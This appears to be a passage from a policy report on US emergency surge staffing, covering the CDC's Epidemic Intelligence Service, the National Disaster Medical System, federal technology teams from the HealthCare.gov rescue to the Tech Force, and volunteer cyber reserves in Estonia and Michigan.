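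In early 2025 the Trump administration began to shrink the federal workforce, starting with probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss because they are new to their jobs. First-year EIS officers were in that group. The corps had about 140 officers in two classes, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. About 30 of them had joined through the US Public Health Service and were not affected.

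On Friday, February 14, first-year officers heard that they would lose their jobs, and early news reports treated the dismissals as done. But the officers were not among the CDC employees who received termination letters late the next day, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, said the wider cuts supported the president's "broader efforts to restructure and streamline the federal government." Anne Schuchat, a former senior CDC official and EIS graduate, had warned that losing the officers would make the country less safe.

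At least 16 of the 24 fellows in the Laboratory Leadership Service, a sister program for laboratory scientists, were dismissed, Newsday (2025) reported. CDC had created the program about ten years earlier, after a series of safety failures in its laboratories, and often sent the fellows to help identify the cause of an outbreak. Stephan Monroe, who once oversaw the reform of those laboratories, called testing "the smoke alarm," and the early trouble with the COVID-19 test suggests that he was right to worry.

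A hiring freeze also threatened the EIS that spring. About half of its officers leave every summer, so the freeze could have halved the corps in a year without any dismissals. In late April incoming officers were already choosing their posts, but HHS had not yet approved hiring them. HHS exempted the EIS in time for a start date of June 30, according to *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program* (CBS News). It also exempted the laboratory program. Officials partly blamed the delay on the number of decisions that now needed HHS approval, but two of them said CDC had also mishandled the request.

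On October 10, during a government shutdown, more than 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices. About 70 were EIS officers, according to the Oman Observer's *Trump administration lays off dozens of CDC officials*. Debra Houry, who had recently resigned as CDC's chief medical officer, told Newsday that two officers were on their way to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She said HHS had chosen people by administrative code, so in most cases everybody in a unit received a notice.

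HHS withdrew about 700 of the notices the next day. Axios' *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* (2025) confirms that the EIS and the staff of CDC's weekly journal were among those spared. An HHS spokesperson said that people who received notices by mistake "were never separated from the agency." In court the department blamed "data discrepancies and processing errors," according to Michigan Public's *With new cuts at CDC, some fear there's 'nobody to answer the phone'* (2025).

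HHS defended the layoffs it had intended. Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said the department was closing "wasteful and duplicative entities" and reining in growth from the Biden administration's pandemic response. About 600 CDC employees still faced dismissal until a federal judge halted the layoffs on October 15 and called them illegal. Those employees remained on paid leave.

Critics worried about the whole agency. By a union's count, CDC had lost about a third of its staff since January, including people on leave. Karen Remley, a former health commissioner of Virginia, said that states used to call CDC for advice or a team of investigators and that now "there's nobody to answer the phone." The EIS was still taking requests, so that was an exaggeration, but losses elsewhere at CDC can weaken the corps because new officers in the field depend on experienced specialists in Atlanta, and on laboratories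 and administrative staff.

### A smaller corps

The corps has shrunk considerably. The table's 2001 figure is calculated from CDC's statement that 136 officers were 93% of the total.

| Date | EIS officers |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2001 | about 146 |
| 2014–2015 | 158 |
| February 2025 | about 140 |
| July 2025 | 95 |
| July 2026 | 87, if the whole incoming class started |

The cuts of 2025 probably explain less of the corps's shrinkage than their timing suggests. The class of 2024, which started before President Trump returned to office, had 48 members in July 2025. If it started at about that size, the class before it had around 90, and the corps shrank mainly because that larger class graduated. This estimate is rough because the figure of 140 comes from news reports and some members of the class of 2024 may have left early.

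Recent classes are also smaller than earlier ones. CDC used to choose about 80 officers a year from more than 500 applicants, according to *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*, which covers 2005 to 2014. For the class of 2026, it had 274 applicants for 40 places. The chance of getting in has hardly changed, so CDC does not seem to have lowered its standards to fill places. But it no longer has enough officers to repeat its response of 2001, when it sent out 136.

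## Disaster medical teams: hospital staff on call to the federal government

EIS officers investigate outbreaks but don't treat the patients. When a disaster overwhelms hospitals in the United States, the federal government can send teams from the National Disaster Medical System (NDMS), an on-call reserve of doctors, nurses, paramedics and other staff. Most members work in ordinary hospitals and clinics. They become paid federal employees when the government activates them, and get no federal salary while they are at their regular jobs. The reserve has about 3,600 members, roughly 40 times as many as the EIS.

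### Created for war, used for hurricanes

The government set up NDMS in 1984 to cope with a surge of patients from a large war or disaster. *Validation of Opportunities to Strengthen the National Disaster Medical System* describes its three parts: a network of civilian hospitals that would admit patients, transport to get them there, and the medical response teams. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that runs the system, says in *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026) that a central purpose was to care for wounded soldiers if a war filled the military and veterans' hospitals.

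The hospital network has never had to take patients from a war. The response teams have gone to hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorist attacks and epidemics, and they stand by at events such as presidential inaugurations. Like the EIS, NDMS began largely as a defense against a military threat and has spent most of its time on other emergencies.

About three-quarters of the members belong to Disaster Medical Assistance Teams. A team usually has about 35 people from the same state or region. *A Disaster Medical Assistance Team Operates a Hurricane Evacuation Shelter* (Rios and Cullen, 2006) compares a team's expertise to that of a small community hospital or a trauma unit. The team brings its own supplies and can put up a field tent with a pharmacy and a laboratory for blood tests. The best-prepared teams are supposed to leave within six hours of activation and be able to treat 250 patients a day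 for three days without new supplies, according to the Database of Health Workforce Innovations.

ASPR wants 85 people on each team's roster so that it can send 35, because many members will be unavailable at any given time. The 85 include 21 registered nurses, 15 paramedics, 10 physicians, and six each of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Most of the others handle supplies, communications, safety and management.

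### How a hospital nurse becomes a federal employee

A hospital nurse who wants to join applies through the government's jobs website. HHS hires her before any disaster happens, as an "intermittent" employee who works for the government occasionally, with no regular hours. She then takes turns on call and must be willing to stay at a disaster site for up to two weeks, according to ASPR.

The HHS secretary activates the reserve. Under the U.S. Code's *National Disaster Medical System*, the secretary can do this without declaring a public health emergency, and can send teams in advance to a place at risk, such as a city in the path of a hurricane.

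ASPR pays team members while they are deployed but not while they are on call. In 2005, teams had to find other money for training or ask members to train unpaid. By 2020, ASPR also paid members to attend in-person training and covered their travel.

While a team member is on duty, the law treats her as an employee of the Public Health Service, so a patient who alleges malpractice has to sue the federal government instead of her. If she is injured, she receives federal compensation calculated as if she worked 40 hours a week all year. Congress added that formula in 2015, presumably because benefits based on a couple of weeks' pay would have been very small. Both protections also apply during authorized training, even if it is unpaid.

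A doctor's or nurse's license from one state is not always valid in another, but federal law lets members of these teams practice in any state where the government sends them, as *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce* explains. Officials also check in advance what procedures each member is qualified to perform. This avoids the credentials problem that kept some volunteers from helping after the anthrax attacks.

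The nurse also has a right to return to her hospital job. The law treats her deployment like military service, so her employer must promptly take her back and may not penalize her for going. She normally has to give advance notice, but HHS can excuse her if the emergency leaves no time, and no court can review that decision.

These rules make it easier for the nurse to go, but members still have a good deal of choice. ASPR's *Disaster Medical Assistance Teams* tells applicants that how often they deploy will depend partly on their personal and professional commitments. The hospital benefits less, because it has to hold her job open and the statute does not provide a replacement while she is away.

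### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

The legal arrangements were mostly in place before Hurricane Katrina, but many teams were not ready. On September 11, 2001, some teams waited in staging areas without clear direction about where to go, according to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026). A 2002 review for HHS found that of the 70 medical assistance teams officials thought were ready, only 29 could operate at all and only 16 could send a full team.

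In 2003 the government moved NDMS from HHS to the new Department of Homeland Security, where it became part of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *The Decline of the National Disaster Medical System* (2005), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, reports that NDMS's annual budget then stayed at $34 million, of which $20 million went to other uses, and that NDMS lost two-thirds of its staff. After the hurricanes of 2004, nine teams complained that their caches were incomplete or missing. One team leader in California had put $11,000 of the team's expenses on a personal credit card and could not get the money back.

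Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. FEMA activated a team from Oregon the next day, and the team set out on August 31. FEMA made the team members arrange their own travel to Houston, where they arrived over 18 hours. Colleagues already at the New Orleans airport told them they were urgently needed, but managers sent them to Baton Rouge first and held them there for nearly two hours. The team reached the airport on September 1, three days after the storm.

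The team arrived without its supplies because FEMA had refused to fly the cache. Two of the 35 members stayed behind to escort it, and it came five days late. Meanwhile, the team had to use older caches that lacked ventilators. For four days managers did not fill orders for essential drugs, because they insisted on faxed forms and the teams had no fax machine. The drugs finally came through the Air Force and a private organization.

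Ten teams eventually treated thousands of evacuees at the airport, Hall (2006) reported in *USA Today*. The group meant to direct them normally had at least 24 people but had only two there, one of whom was the commander of a team from Washington State. At the Superdome, where tens of thousands of people had taken shelter, a single team from New Mexico and then one from California provided care. Officials pulled the California team out on September 1 after someone shot a National Guard officer and robbed a doctor. The team left behind nearly half a million dollars' worth of equipment, and a team from Rhode Island went in the next day.

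Democratic staff wrote the House report, and they had an interest in blaming a Republican administration. CBS News reported that a Homeland Security spokesman denied the system was flawed or underfunded. But the staff relied heavily on the government's internal reviews and on the Oregon team's account, *Hurricane Katrina* by Miller, McNamara and Jui (2005). In 2006 a Republican Congress returned NDMS to HHS, as one of those internal reviews had recommended.

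The doctors and nurses came quickly once FEMA called them. The Oregon team met the system's usual standard of arriving 48 to 72 hours after a disaster, but patients at the airport needed help sooner. Most of the other failures involved supplies, transport and management. An AI reserve could fail in the same way if its experts arrived within a day and then waited a week for access to the faulty system.

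Later deployments have not always been faster. *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce* (2020) reports that organized teams have sometimes taken at least ten days to reach a site and start work, and attributes the delays to bureaucracy.

### Too few people on the roster

When several hurricanes struck Texas, Florida, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands in 2017, NDMS ran short of staff. HHS had to rely on the Department of Defense and other agencies for medical personnel, although the military could easily have been busy elsewhere. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020) examined what HHS had done about the shortage. The table compares the number of NDMS members in December 2019 with the target ASPR set in 2018.

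| Type of team | Members | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster medical assistance | 2,703 | 4,845 |
| Trauma and critical care | 212 | 354 |
| Mortuary and identification of the dead | 611 | 860 |
| Victim information | 51 | 52 |
| Veterinary | 90 | 179 |
| Total | 3,667 | 6,290 |

The medical assistance teams had 56% of the members they wanted. Their 2,703 members were enough to fill about 32 of the 57 teams at 85 people each. ASPR could still send 35 people under any team's name by borrowing members from other teams, but it could not expect to do so for all 57 at once.

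GAO also doubted the target. ASPR had set it by multiplying the number of teams by the number of positions on each. It had not worked out how many people a nationwide emergency or several simultaneous disasters would require, or which specialists children, pregnant women and elderly patients would need. It also had not considered the Public Health Service's uniformed officers, 2,127 of whom were available to provide medical care. ASPR officials said these officers mostly did administrative work when deployed, but GAO pointed out that they had recently cared for patients in nursing homes and field hospitals.

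Hiring was slow even after Congress let HHS skip some of the usual steps. That authority ran from February to November 2018, and 1,447 people accepted offers under it. On March 18, 2020, as COVID-19 spread across the country, 163 of them were still waiting for HHS to finish hiring them, some more than 16 months after their offers. HHS had also given this group two-year appointments instead of indefinite ones, so it would soon have to process their renewals. ASPR and the department's hiring office each told GAO that the other had made that decision.

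Training was also limited. Members had to complete seven online courses on preparedness, most of them only once in their careers. ASPR considered in-person training more useful but could not afford much of it. In fiscal year 2019 it held its basic hands-on course for medical assistance teams six times, with up to 42 places each, enough for about 9% of the members. It did not hold the follow-up exercise, in which members practice leaving at short notice.

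ASPR had little idea whether the training worked. It sent trainees an optional survey with four open questions, none of them about course quality. GAO was particularly concerned about the online lesson on putting on and removing protective equipment, because ASPR would learn of any weakness only after members had gone to an outbreak. HHS objected that GAO had no examples of this happening. GAO, which had not described any known infections, replied that the risk was real.

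### COVID-19 and the nurses who already had patients

By March 27, 2020, ASPR had sent about 1,200 members, or a third of the reserve, to help with COVID-19. Some helped move Americans to quarantine from two cruise ships with infected passengers, the Diamond Princess in Japan and the Grand Princess in California. Teams later supported mass vaccination.

HHS had left the reserve out of its planning for COVID-19 because it considered a pandemic outside the main scope of NDMS. In its reply to GAO, the department said that during a pandemic members should be helping through their civilian jobs, for example in hospitals.

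This counted the same nurses twice across the country, since their own hospitals would need them in a pandemic too. The conflict is usually smaller after a hurricane, because nurses can leave hospitals that are working normally to help at ones that are not. Even then, members who live in the affected state may already be treating hurricane victims. In a pandemic, almost every hospital may be short of nurses, and moving them between full hospitals does not increase the total number available.

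Moving a hospital worker can still help if the epidemic is much worse in one place than another, as it was in early 2020. The cruise ships were also a good use of the reserve, because no local hospital had enough spare staff to collect hundreds of passengers. But HHS could not count all 3,667 members of the reserve as additional workers, and it did not know in advance how many their hospitals could spare.

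In its disagreement with HHS, GAO was right that the target should account for a nationwide emergency. But if HHS met a higher target by recruiting from the same hospitals, the roster would grow without adding any staff for a pandemic. To add staff, HHS would have to recruit people whose ordinary jobs are less urgent in an epidemic, such as recently retired nurses or doctors in administrative posts. Public Health Service officers help somewhat because they mostly work for federal agencies, though some of those agencies also have more to do in a pandemic.

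The law that governs NDMS addresses part of the problem by requiring HHS to decide who has priority when a person has promised emergency services to both NDMS and another organization. It is less clear whether this covers a nurse's everyday job, which she has not promised to anyone as an emergency service. Her right to return to that job does not ease the conflict for the hospital, because it removes one reason she might have stayed.

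NDMS could still respond to a local disaster during the pandemic. When Hurricane Laura hit Louisiana in August 2020, NDMS sent several 35-person teams to three badly damaged hospitals. *Adapting a Federal Disaster Medical Assistance Team to Operate During a Pandemic* (Garrett, 2020) describes how staff at one site rearranged their tents and changed how they sorted and treated patients to reduce the risk of infection.

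### A lower target and a hiring stop

In February 2023 ASPR told GAO that its target of 6,290 allowed for two large catastrophes. Seven months later it cut the target to 4,575 after a study based on two successive hurricanes. ASPR said the smaller reserve would be more flexible and cost less without losing capability. It also said it had considered its hiring difficulties and limited funds, so the new figure partly reflects what ASPR thought it could achieve.

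| | December 2019 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 3,667 | 3,569 |
| Target | 6,290 | 4,575 |
| Shortfall | 2,623 | 1,006 |

The shortfall fell by more than 60%, but only because ASPR lowered the target. The reserve itself lost 98 people.

The remaining gap is unlikely to close soon. In May 2026 ASPR officials told GAO that they had decided to stop hiring and spend their limited money on keeping current members trained and ready. They still say they need 4,575 people. The decision is sensible if the alternative is a longer list of people who have never practiced together, but without hiring, the reserve will shrink as members retire or leave.

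Training depends on irregular funding too. In August 2022 ASPR trained more than 1,400 members in person, its first event of that kind. By the end of 2023 it expected to have no money for further sessions, and officials said that for several years they had been able to train members only with supplemental funds, which Congress provides outside the regular budget. ASPR has improved its evaluation of training by requiring members to complete a survey to get credit for an online course.

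The reserve's authority to hire members directly when it has too few is temporary and expires on December 31, 2026. PolicyRisk's *National Disaster Medical System* lists 12 extensions since 2021, including one for only three weeks. In November 2026 Congress was still considering a bill to renew the wider preparedness law. Direct hiring is faster, but it will do little for the reserve until ASPR can afford new members.

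### Checking a team before a disaster

The 2002 review showed how far officials can overestimate their own teams. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs an international system in which outsiders check medical teams in advance. The system was a response to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when many foreign teams arrived without the skills or equipment that the injured needed. WHO's standards, first published in 2013 and later revised, sort teams by the care they can provide.

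| WHO type | Care | Minimum capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, mobile | Outpatient emergency care at changing locations | 50 patients a day |
| 1, fixed | Outpatient emergency care at one site | 100 patients a day |
| 2 | Emergency surgery and inpatient care | 20 beds; 7 major or 15 minor operations a day |
| 3 | Complex surgery and intensive care for referred patients | 40 beds; 15 major or 30 minor operations a day |

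Specialized teams, such as those for burns or rehabilitation, can join a larger team or a local hospital. Every team must meet standards in areas such as staff qualifications, medical records, clean water and waste, and must bring enough supplies to avoid burdening the country it is helping.

A team that wants WHO's approval first works with a mentor and assembles evidence that it meets the standards. WHO staff and experts from other teams then visit to inspect its equipment and question its members. If the team passes, WHO adds it to a public list, and the team must repeat the process after five years. After an earthquake, a government can use the list to decide quickly which offers of help to accept.

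Countries also build such teams for use at home. Ethiopia started one in August 2018 after years of disorganized responses to emergencies, according to *The Ethiopian emergency medical team*. The health ministry gave a four-day course in disaster management to doctors, nurses and other staff, who then trained colleagues in the regions. The teams have since worked at large public gatherings, in conflicts and after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 2019. A short course can spread the basics quickly, but an inspection gives better evidence that a team has working equipment and can treat as many patients as it promises.

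A US team that could treat 250 people a day would comfortably exceed the minimum patient capacity for a fixed Type 1 team. An inspector who opened the caches in 2005 could have found that ventilators were missing before Katrina hit. To predict how the same team would do in a pandemic, the inspector would also have to ask the members' hospitals how many members could leave.

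## US government technology teams, from HealthCare.gov to the Tech Force

The disaster medical reserve settles its members' legal status, pay and protections in advance. The US government had made no such arrangements for software engineers when it needed them in an emergency in October 2013.

HealthCare.gov was the website where people in states without their own insurance marketplace could buy coverage under President Barack Obama's health reform. It opened on October 1 and began to crash within two hours. Only six people managed to choose a plan that day, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's internal watchdog.

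The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), another part of HHS, had hired several contractors to build the site. Officials at first blamed the 250,000 simultaneous visitors, about five times what they had expected, but the software also had serious faults. Every visitor had to pass through one login system, but QSSI, the company that built it, later said it had not known this. Each contractor monitored only its own part, so nobody could see how the whole site was performing. A government shutdown that began the same morning left the CMS offices running the project with about a third of their usual staff.

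### Two weeks to ask for help

*Obama's Trauma Team* (Brill, 2014) describes White House meetings in which the only way to tell whether HealthCare.gov was working was to open a laptop and try it. On October 17 the president's chief of staff visited CMS and learned that only three in ten people could get onto the site. Obama wanted to know whether to repair it or start again.

A repair team of six gathered outside the West Wing at 7:15 the next morning, and a seventh member, Mikey Dickerson of Google, joined later by phone, according to Smith (2023), who was on the team. Three already worked for the government, including Todd Park, the White House's chief technology officer, who had chosen the group. Of the four outsiders, Dickerson, Smith and Gabriel Burt had worked on Obama's 2012 campaign or for the Democratic Party, and Park found them largely through those connections.

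No law or contract required them to come. They offered to work unpaid, but officials told them that government rules did not let volunteers stay for long, so QSSI hired them as hourly workers at what Dickerson called a fraction of his Google pay. Their authority over other companies' engineers came from the White House, which had put Park and Jeff Zients, a business executive and former budget official, in charge of the repair.

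The slowest stage was the decision to send for help, which took more than two weeks. CMS knew about the failure within hours, and the first engineers arrived within a day or so of the decision. A standing team could hardly have traveled faster, but it could have started earlier if CMS had recognized that it needed help and asked. On September 26, five days before the launch, CMS officials found that the site could handle far fewer users than planned, and they asked a contractor to double its computing capacity in three days. The inspector general found that CMS leaders had received other warnings and done little about them.

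### How the site recovered

On their first night, the newcomers spent about five hours building a dashboard that showed how many people were using the site and where they were getting stuck. They used it to find a simple mistake. The site searched its full database every time a user needed information, instead of keeping the most common items in a faster store called a cache. Adding a cache cut the average page load time from eight seconds to two on October 22. The next day the team told the White House that the site would work for the vast majority of users by the end of November.

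From October 24, Dickerson held meetings every morning and evening. The people who knew most about a problem were supposed to speak, whatever their rank, and everyone had to focus on problems that could hurt the site in the next day or two. When an engineer admitted to having probably caused an outage, Dickerson asked the room to applaud. CMS brought the scattered staff together in one operations center in Maryland, put QSSI in charge of coordinating the other contractors, and assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. Before CMS bought proper monitoring tools, the team had often learned from CNN that the site was down.

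CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013) gives the results by week.

| Week ending | Time the site was working | Page errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2 | 42.9% | about 6% (October average) |
| November 9 | 71.9% | about 2% |
| November 16 | 93.3% | about 1% |
| November 23 | 92.4% | about 0.75% |
| November 30 | 95.1% | about 0.75% |

The figure in the first row is low largely because equipment failed at a data center on October 27 and again on October 29. By Brill's figures, the two outages lasted 77 hours, or about 80% of the time lost that week. (The inspector general puts them at 24 and 36 hours.) CMS recorded almost no new software fixes in the following week, so the jump to 71.9% probably came mainly from the data center staying up. But the site had also been down about 60% of the time in some earlier weeks of October, so the overall improvement was more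 than a rebound from these two outages. The team made about 350 more fixes between November 9 and 30, and pages now loaded in under a second. At 95.1%, the site was still unavailable for about eight hours a week.

On December 23, just before a deadline, 129,000 people enrolled, about five times as many as in all of October. By the end of March, 5.4 million people had chosen plans through HealthCare.gov.

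Brill gives most of the credit to the outsiders, but the inspector general, whose staff interviewed 86 officials and contractors, spreads it more widely. One CMS official told the staff, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge." The contractors' engineers did much of the repair work, and new hardware greatly increased the site's capacity. The outsiders did bring experience that the project lacked. When the system that issued applicants' ID numbers became overloaded in November, Smith recognized the problem from "basically everything I've ever worked on before," but his first patch produced IDs with the wrong number of digits, and the team had to remove it.

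The team would have struggled to keep up the pace for much longer. Members sometimes slept only five or ten hours in three or four days. Burt had packed for two or three days and got home seven weeks later.

### From one rescue to standing teams

In August 2014 the White House set up the US Digital Service, under Dickerson, to repeat the approach on other projects. The service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* describes the rescue as evidence of what small teams of skilled engineers could do for the government. In March 2014 the General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, had already created a similar team called 18F, named after its office at 18th and F Streets in Washington. An older program, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, had supplied one member of the HealthCare.gov team. The Biden administration later added the US Digital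 Corps for people early in their careers.

The terms below come from *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), testimony to Congress by a GAO director, and *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to President Biden by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force.

| Program | Started | Members | Length of service | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 2012 | Senior technologists | One year | 55 expected in 2024 |
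| 18F | 2014 | Designers, developers and other specialists | Up to two years, with the option of two more | 173 in 2016 |
| US Digital Service | 2014 | Senior engineers and designers | Up to two years, with the option of two more | About 98 in 2015, over 200 in 2024 |
| US Digital Corps | 2021 | Early-career technologists | Two years, then a permanent federal job | 159 expected in 2024 |

18F and the Digital Service hired most of their staff under Schedule A, a set of rules that lets agencies appoint qualified people without the usual competitive examination. In November 2015, 52 members of the Digital Service held Schedule A appointments and another 39 were intermittent consultants. The disaster medical reserve also relies on intermittent status, so the Digital Service could have used it to keep engineers on call. It seems to have used intermittent appointments partly as a trial period,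 since some consultants later moved to Schedule A.

The government paid these people less than they could earn elsewhere, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force says it cannot match private pay for technical roles. A limited term makes the lower pay easier to accept. The head of the Digital Service also preferred turnover because it kept bringing in new ideas.

The two largest teams of the Obama years, the Digital Service and 18F, were funded differently. The Digital Service had its own funding and usually approached agencies itself. 18F waited for agencies to ask, signed an agreement with each and charged for its time. It lost $9.5 million in fiscal year 2015 and expected to lose another $14.9 million in 2016, which would bring its losses over its first three years to about $33 million. A team that has to find a paying customer before it starts work is poorly placed to respond to an emergency.

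### Satisfied customers and wary officials

GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) surveyed managers of projects that the two teams had helped. Of the 26 who replied about 18F, 23 were satisfied and three were moderately dissatisfied. All nine who replied about the Digital Service were satisfied, but four others did not reply. One 18F project took six weeks to produce a working first version of a website that tracked how well federal sites followed security and other good practices.

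Managers' satisfaction does not prove that the public got better services. GAO found that the Digital Service had performance measures for only one of its goals, and recommended measuring results. The Digital Service replied in 2021 that it judged success project by project. The White House budget office, which was responsible for the Digital Service's goals, told GAO in 2022 and 2024 that it would do nothing more about the recommendation. Some projects had impressive results. On HealthCare.gov, the Digital Service helped CMS replace the troubled login system with one that worked 99.99% of the time, and a new application form raised the share of users who finished it from about 55% to 85%.

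Relations with the agencies were more difficult. Federal law makes each agency's chief information officer responsible for its technology, but under White House policy the agencies' own digital teams were to report to the agency's head or deputy. Only one of the four agencies GAO examined had defined how its team and its chief information officer should work together. Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) reported GAO's concern that these officers were being left out of decisions.

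The White House wanted digital teams inside 25 agencies. Six had agreed on charters by 2016, and only three still had teams in February 2021. Most agencies without plans for a team said they had not received the money for one, though some may also have resisted the idea.

Dickerson told Congress that the Digital Service did best with small teams, supportive agency leaders and close cooperation with existing contractors, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016). The HealthCare.gov team was fortunate to get that cooperation. An outside team needs the original engineers because they know the code, and Mike Abbott, a technology investor who advised on the rescue, said he would have favored building a new site if they had refused to cooperate.

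The Digital Service also worked on at least one emergency after HealthCare.gov. In 2015 it helped the State Department stabilize its consular database during an outage that lasted several weeks. This is the closest example in the evaluations to the work of a standing corps, but the evaluations include no figures for how quickly the engineers arrived or how much time they saved.

### The AI hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

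President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, included a "National AI Talent Surge." The surge filled ordinary government jobs and was not a response to an emergency. The new employees were to help agencies use AI, write and enforce rules for it, and support research.

By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly, the Presidential Innovation Fellows had taken on 21, and the Digital Service one. The White House put the total at more than 200 that July. The count included lawyers, program managers and recruiters in "AI-enabling" roles, so not everyone counted was an AI expert.

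The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received over 2,500 applications for these roles in the two weeks after the order. The Digital Service attracted 507 applicants with AI or related expertise, of whom it had hired one by March and expected to hire eight more by May. Many applicants may have been unsuitable, but the figures suggest that the government's limited capacity to select and hire people was a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest.

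The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, tried to speed up hiring by letting agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for some AI jobs. The Department of Homeland Security used this authority to recruit a 50-person AI Corps. Other agencies, not counting the Pentagon, planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed at least 350 beyond that. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

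### DOGE and the Tech Force

On the same day, January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order that repurposed the Digital Service and renamed it the US DOGE Service. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was his project to cut federal spending and staff. The order directed agencies to set up DOGE teams of at least four people and to give the service prompt access to their unclassified computer systems. Unions and states sued over the access that followed. On March 1, the General Services Administration closed 18F, another of the government's main technology teams.

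The government soon began recruiting again. In December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM reviews applications centrally, then offers candidates to agencies. It wanted 1,000 people in the first group. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) describes the slow start.

| 2026 | Tech Force members at work |
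| --- | --- |
| May | 10, with about 200 hired |
| June | about 60 |
| November | about 500 |

The Tech Force took longer to get its first ten members to work than HealthCare.gov took to fail and largely recover. Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said onboarding new employees took a long time even after OPM had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal cloud computing program, wrote that federal law's preference for military veterans had made hiring harder. He was temporarily put on administrative leave over the post. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the Tech Force was "going really well," and a spokesperson promised that it would reach its goal. Hiring sped up a great deal after June.

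The Pentagon has its own branch of the Tech Force, called War Force, which operates in partnership with OPM (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Its young recruits serve for two years, and their main task is to put AI to use in the department (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). NASA has had a similar branch since March, and Kupor plans more for other departments.

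The Digital Corps survived the change of administration. Its largest class so far graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so most of the class probably joined in 2024, when the Biden administration was expanding the program. Kupor told the graduates that "this government has starved for talent."

### Could these engineers answer an emergency?

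For now, these programs mainly staff ordinary projects. The Digital Service's *2016 Report to Congress* ranked possible projects first by how much they would help the people in greatest need, which favors benefits and public services over preparing for rare disasters. War Force recruits are supposed to modernize the Pentagon's technology. The Tech Force's published terms include nothing resembling a call-up, and proposals for a part-time Tech Force Reserve concern a separate group.

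The engineers could still be very useful in a crisis. They are already on the federal payroll, which avoids the problem of 2013. Seven people began the HealthCare.gov rescue, and a team of ten would take only about 2% of the Tech Force from its regular work. Taking one engineer from each of ten host agencies would meet less objection than taking all ten from one agency.

Someone would first need the authority to reassign Tech Force members in an emergency. The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) tells both recruits and host agencies from the start that officers can be called away. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could write the same condition into Tech Force appointments and name an official who can use it. OPM would also need a current list of each member's skills and clearances, and would have to check whether members' own agencies would need them in the same emergency. In an attack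 on the power grid, for example, the Department of Energy would need its own engineers.

Smith describes the HealthCare.gov team as experienced technologists, and they were useful because they had seen similar failures before. Most Tech Force members are at the start of their careers, so a Tech Force team would need senior engineers to support it, as specialists in Atlanta support EIS officers. For an AI emergency, it would also need people who understand how advanced models behave, which is a different skill from repairing websites.

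The team would also need access to the failing system. At HealthCare.gov, the contractors gave the newcomers access, and CMS could require this because it was paying the contractors. The DOGE order covered unclassified government systems. Neither arrangement would give a federal engineer access to an AI company's model or a classified network, so the government would have to negotiate that access beforehand.

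OPM could test much of this with a small drill. It could assign ten engineers to another agency without warning on a Monday and count how many have working logins by Friday.

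## Cyber reserves: private security experts on call

Unlike members of the Tech Force, experts in a cyber reserve keep their industry jobs, where they deal with real attacks all year. But their employers may need them during the same emergency as the government does.

Estonia and several US states enroll individual volunteers. The European Union (EU) signs contracts with security companies, which supply the people.

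### Estonia's volunteers

In late April 2007, Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn. Over the next three weeks, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic, making many of them unreachable. Engineers from banks and internet providers, many of whom already knew each other, helped the government's small response team defend the networks, though they had no formal duty to do so.

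Estonia later organized such people into the Cyber Defence Unit, formally set up in 2011 within the Defence League, a volunteer military organization. Members keep their civilian jobs and serve without pay. The unit can support both companies and the armed forces, and it accepts lawyers and other professionals as well as network engineers.

Because Estonia put the unit inside the League, it did not have to create a new kind of organization. The League now operates under the Riigikogu's *Estonian Defence League Act* (2013), which parliament has amended repeatedly. NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn published a legal and organizational study of the unit, *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* by Kaska, Osula and Stinissen (2013). The unit's members have helped the center run Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks against a live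 attack.

Other countries often treat the unit as a model, but much of its reputation comes from the response to the 2007 attacks, which happened before it existed. That response showed that volunteers from industry can help in a national emergency. It is weaker evidence for the formal unit, whose public record seems to consist mainly of training and exercises.

### Michigan and Ohio

Michigan created the first volunteer cyber corps in the United States in 2013, according to the National Governors Association (2022). Merit Network, a nonprofit that provides internet service to Michigan's universities and schools, recruited members largely by word of mouth. Applicants took an online test of their security skills and then had a background check, according to NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. The first goal was to form ten five-person teams, one for each region of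 the state.

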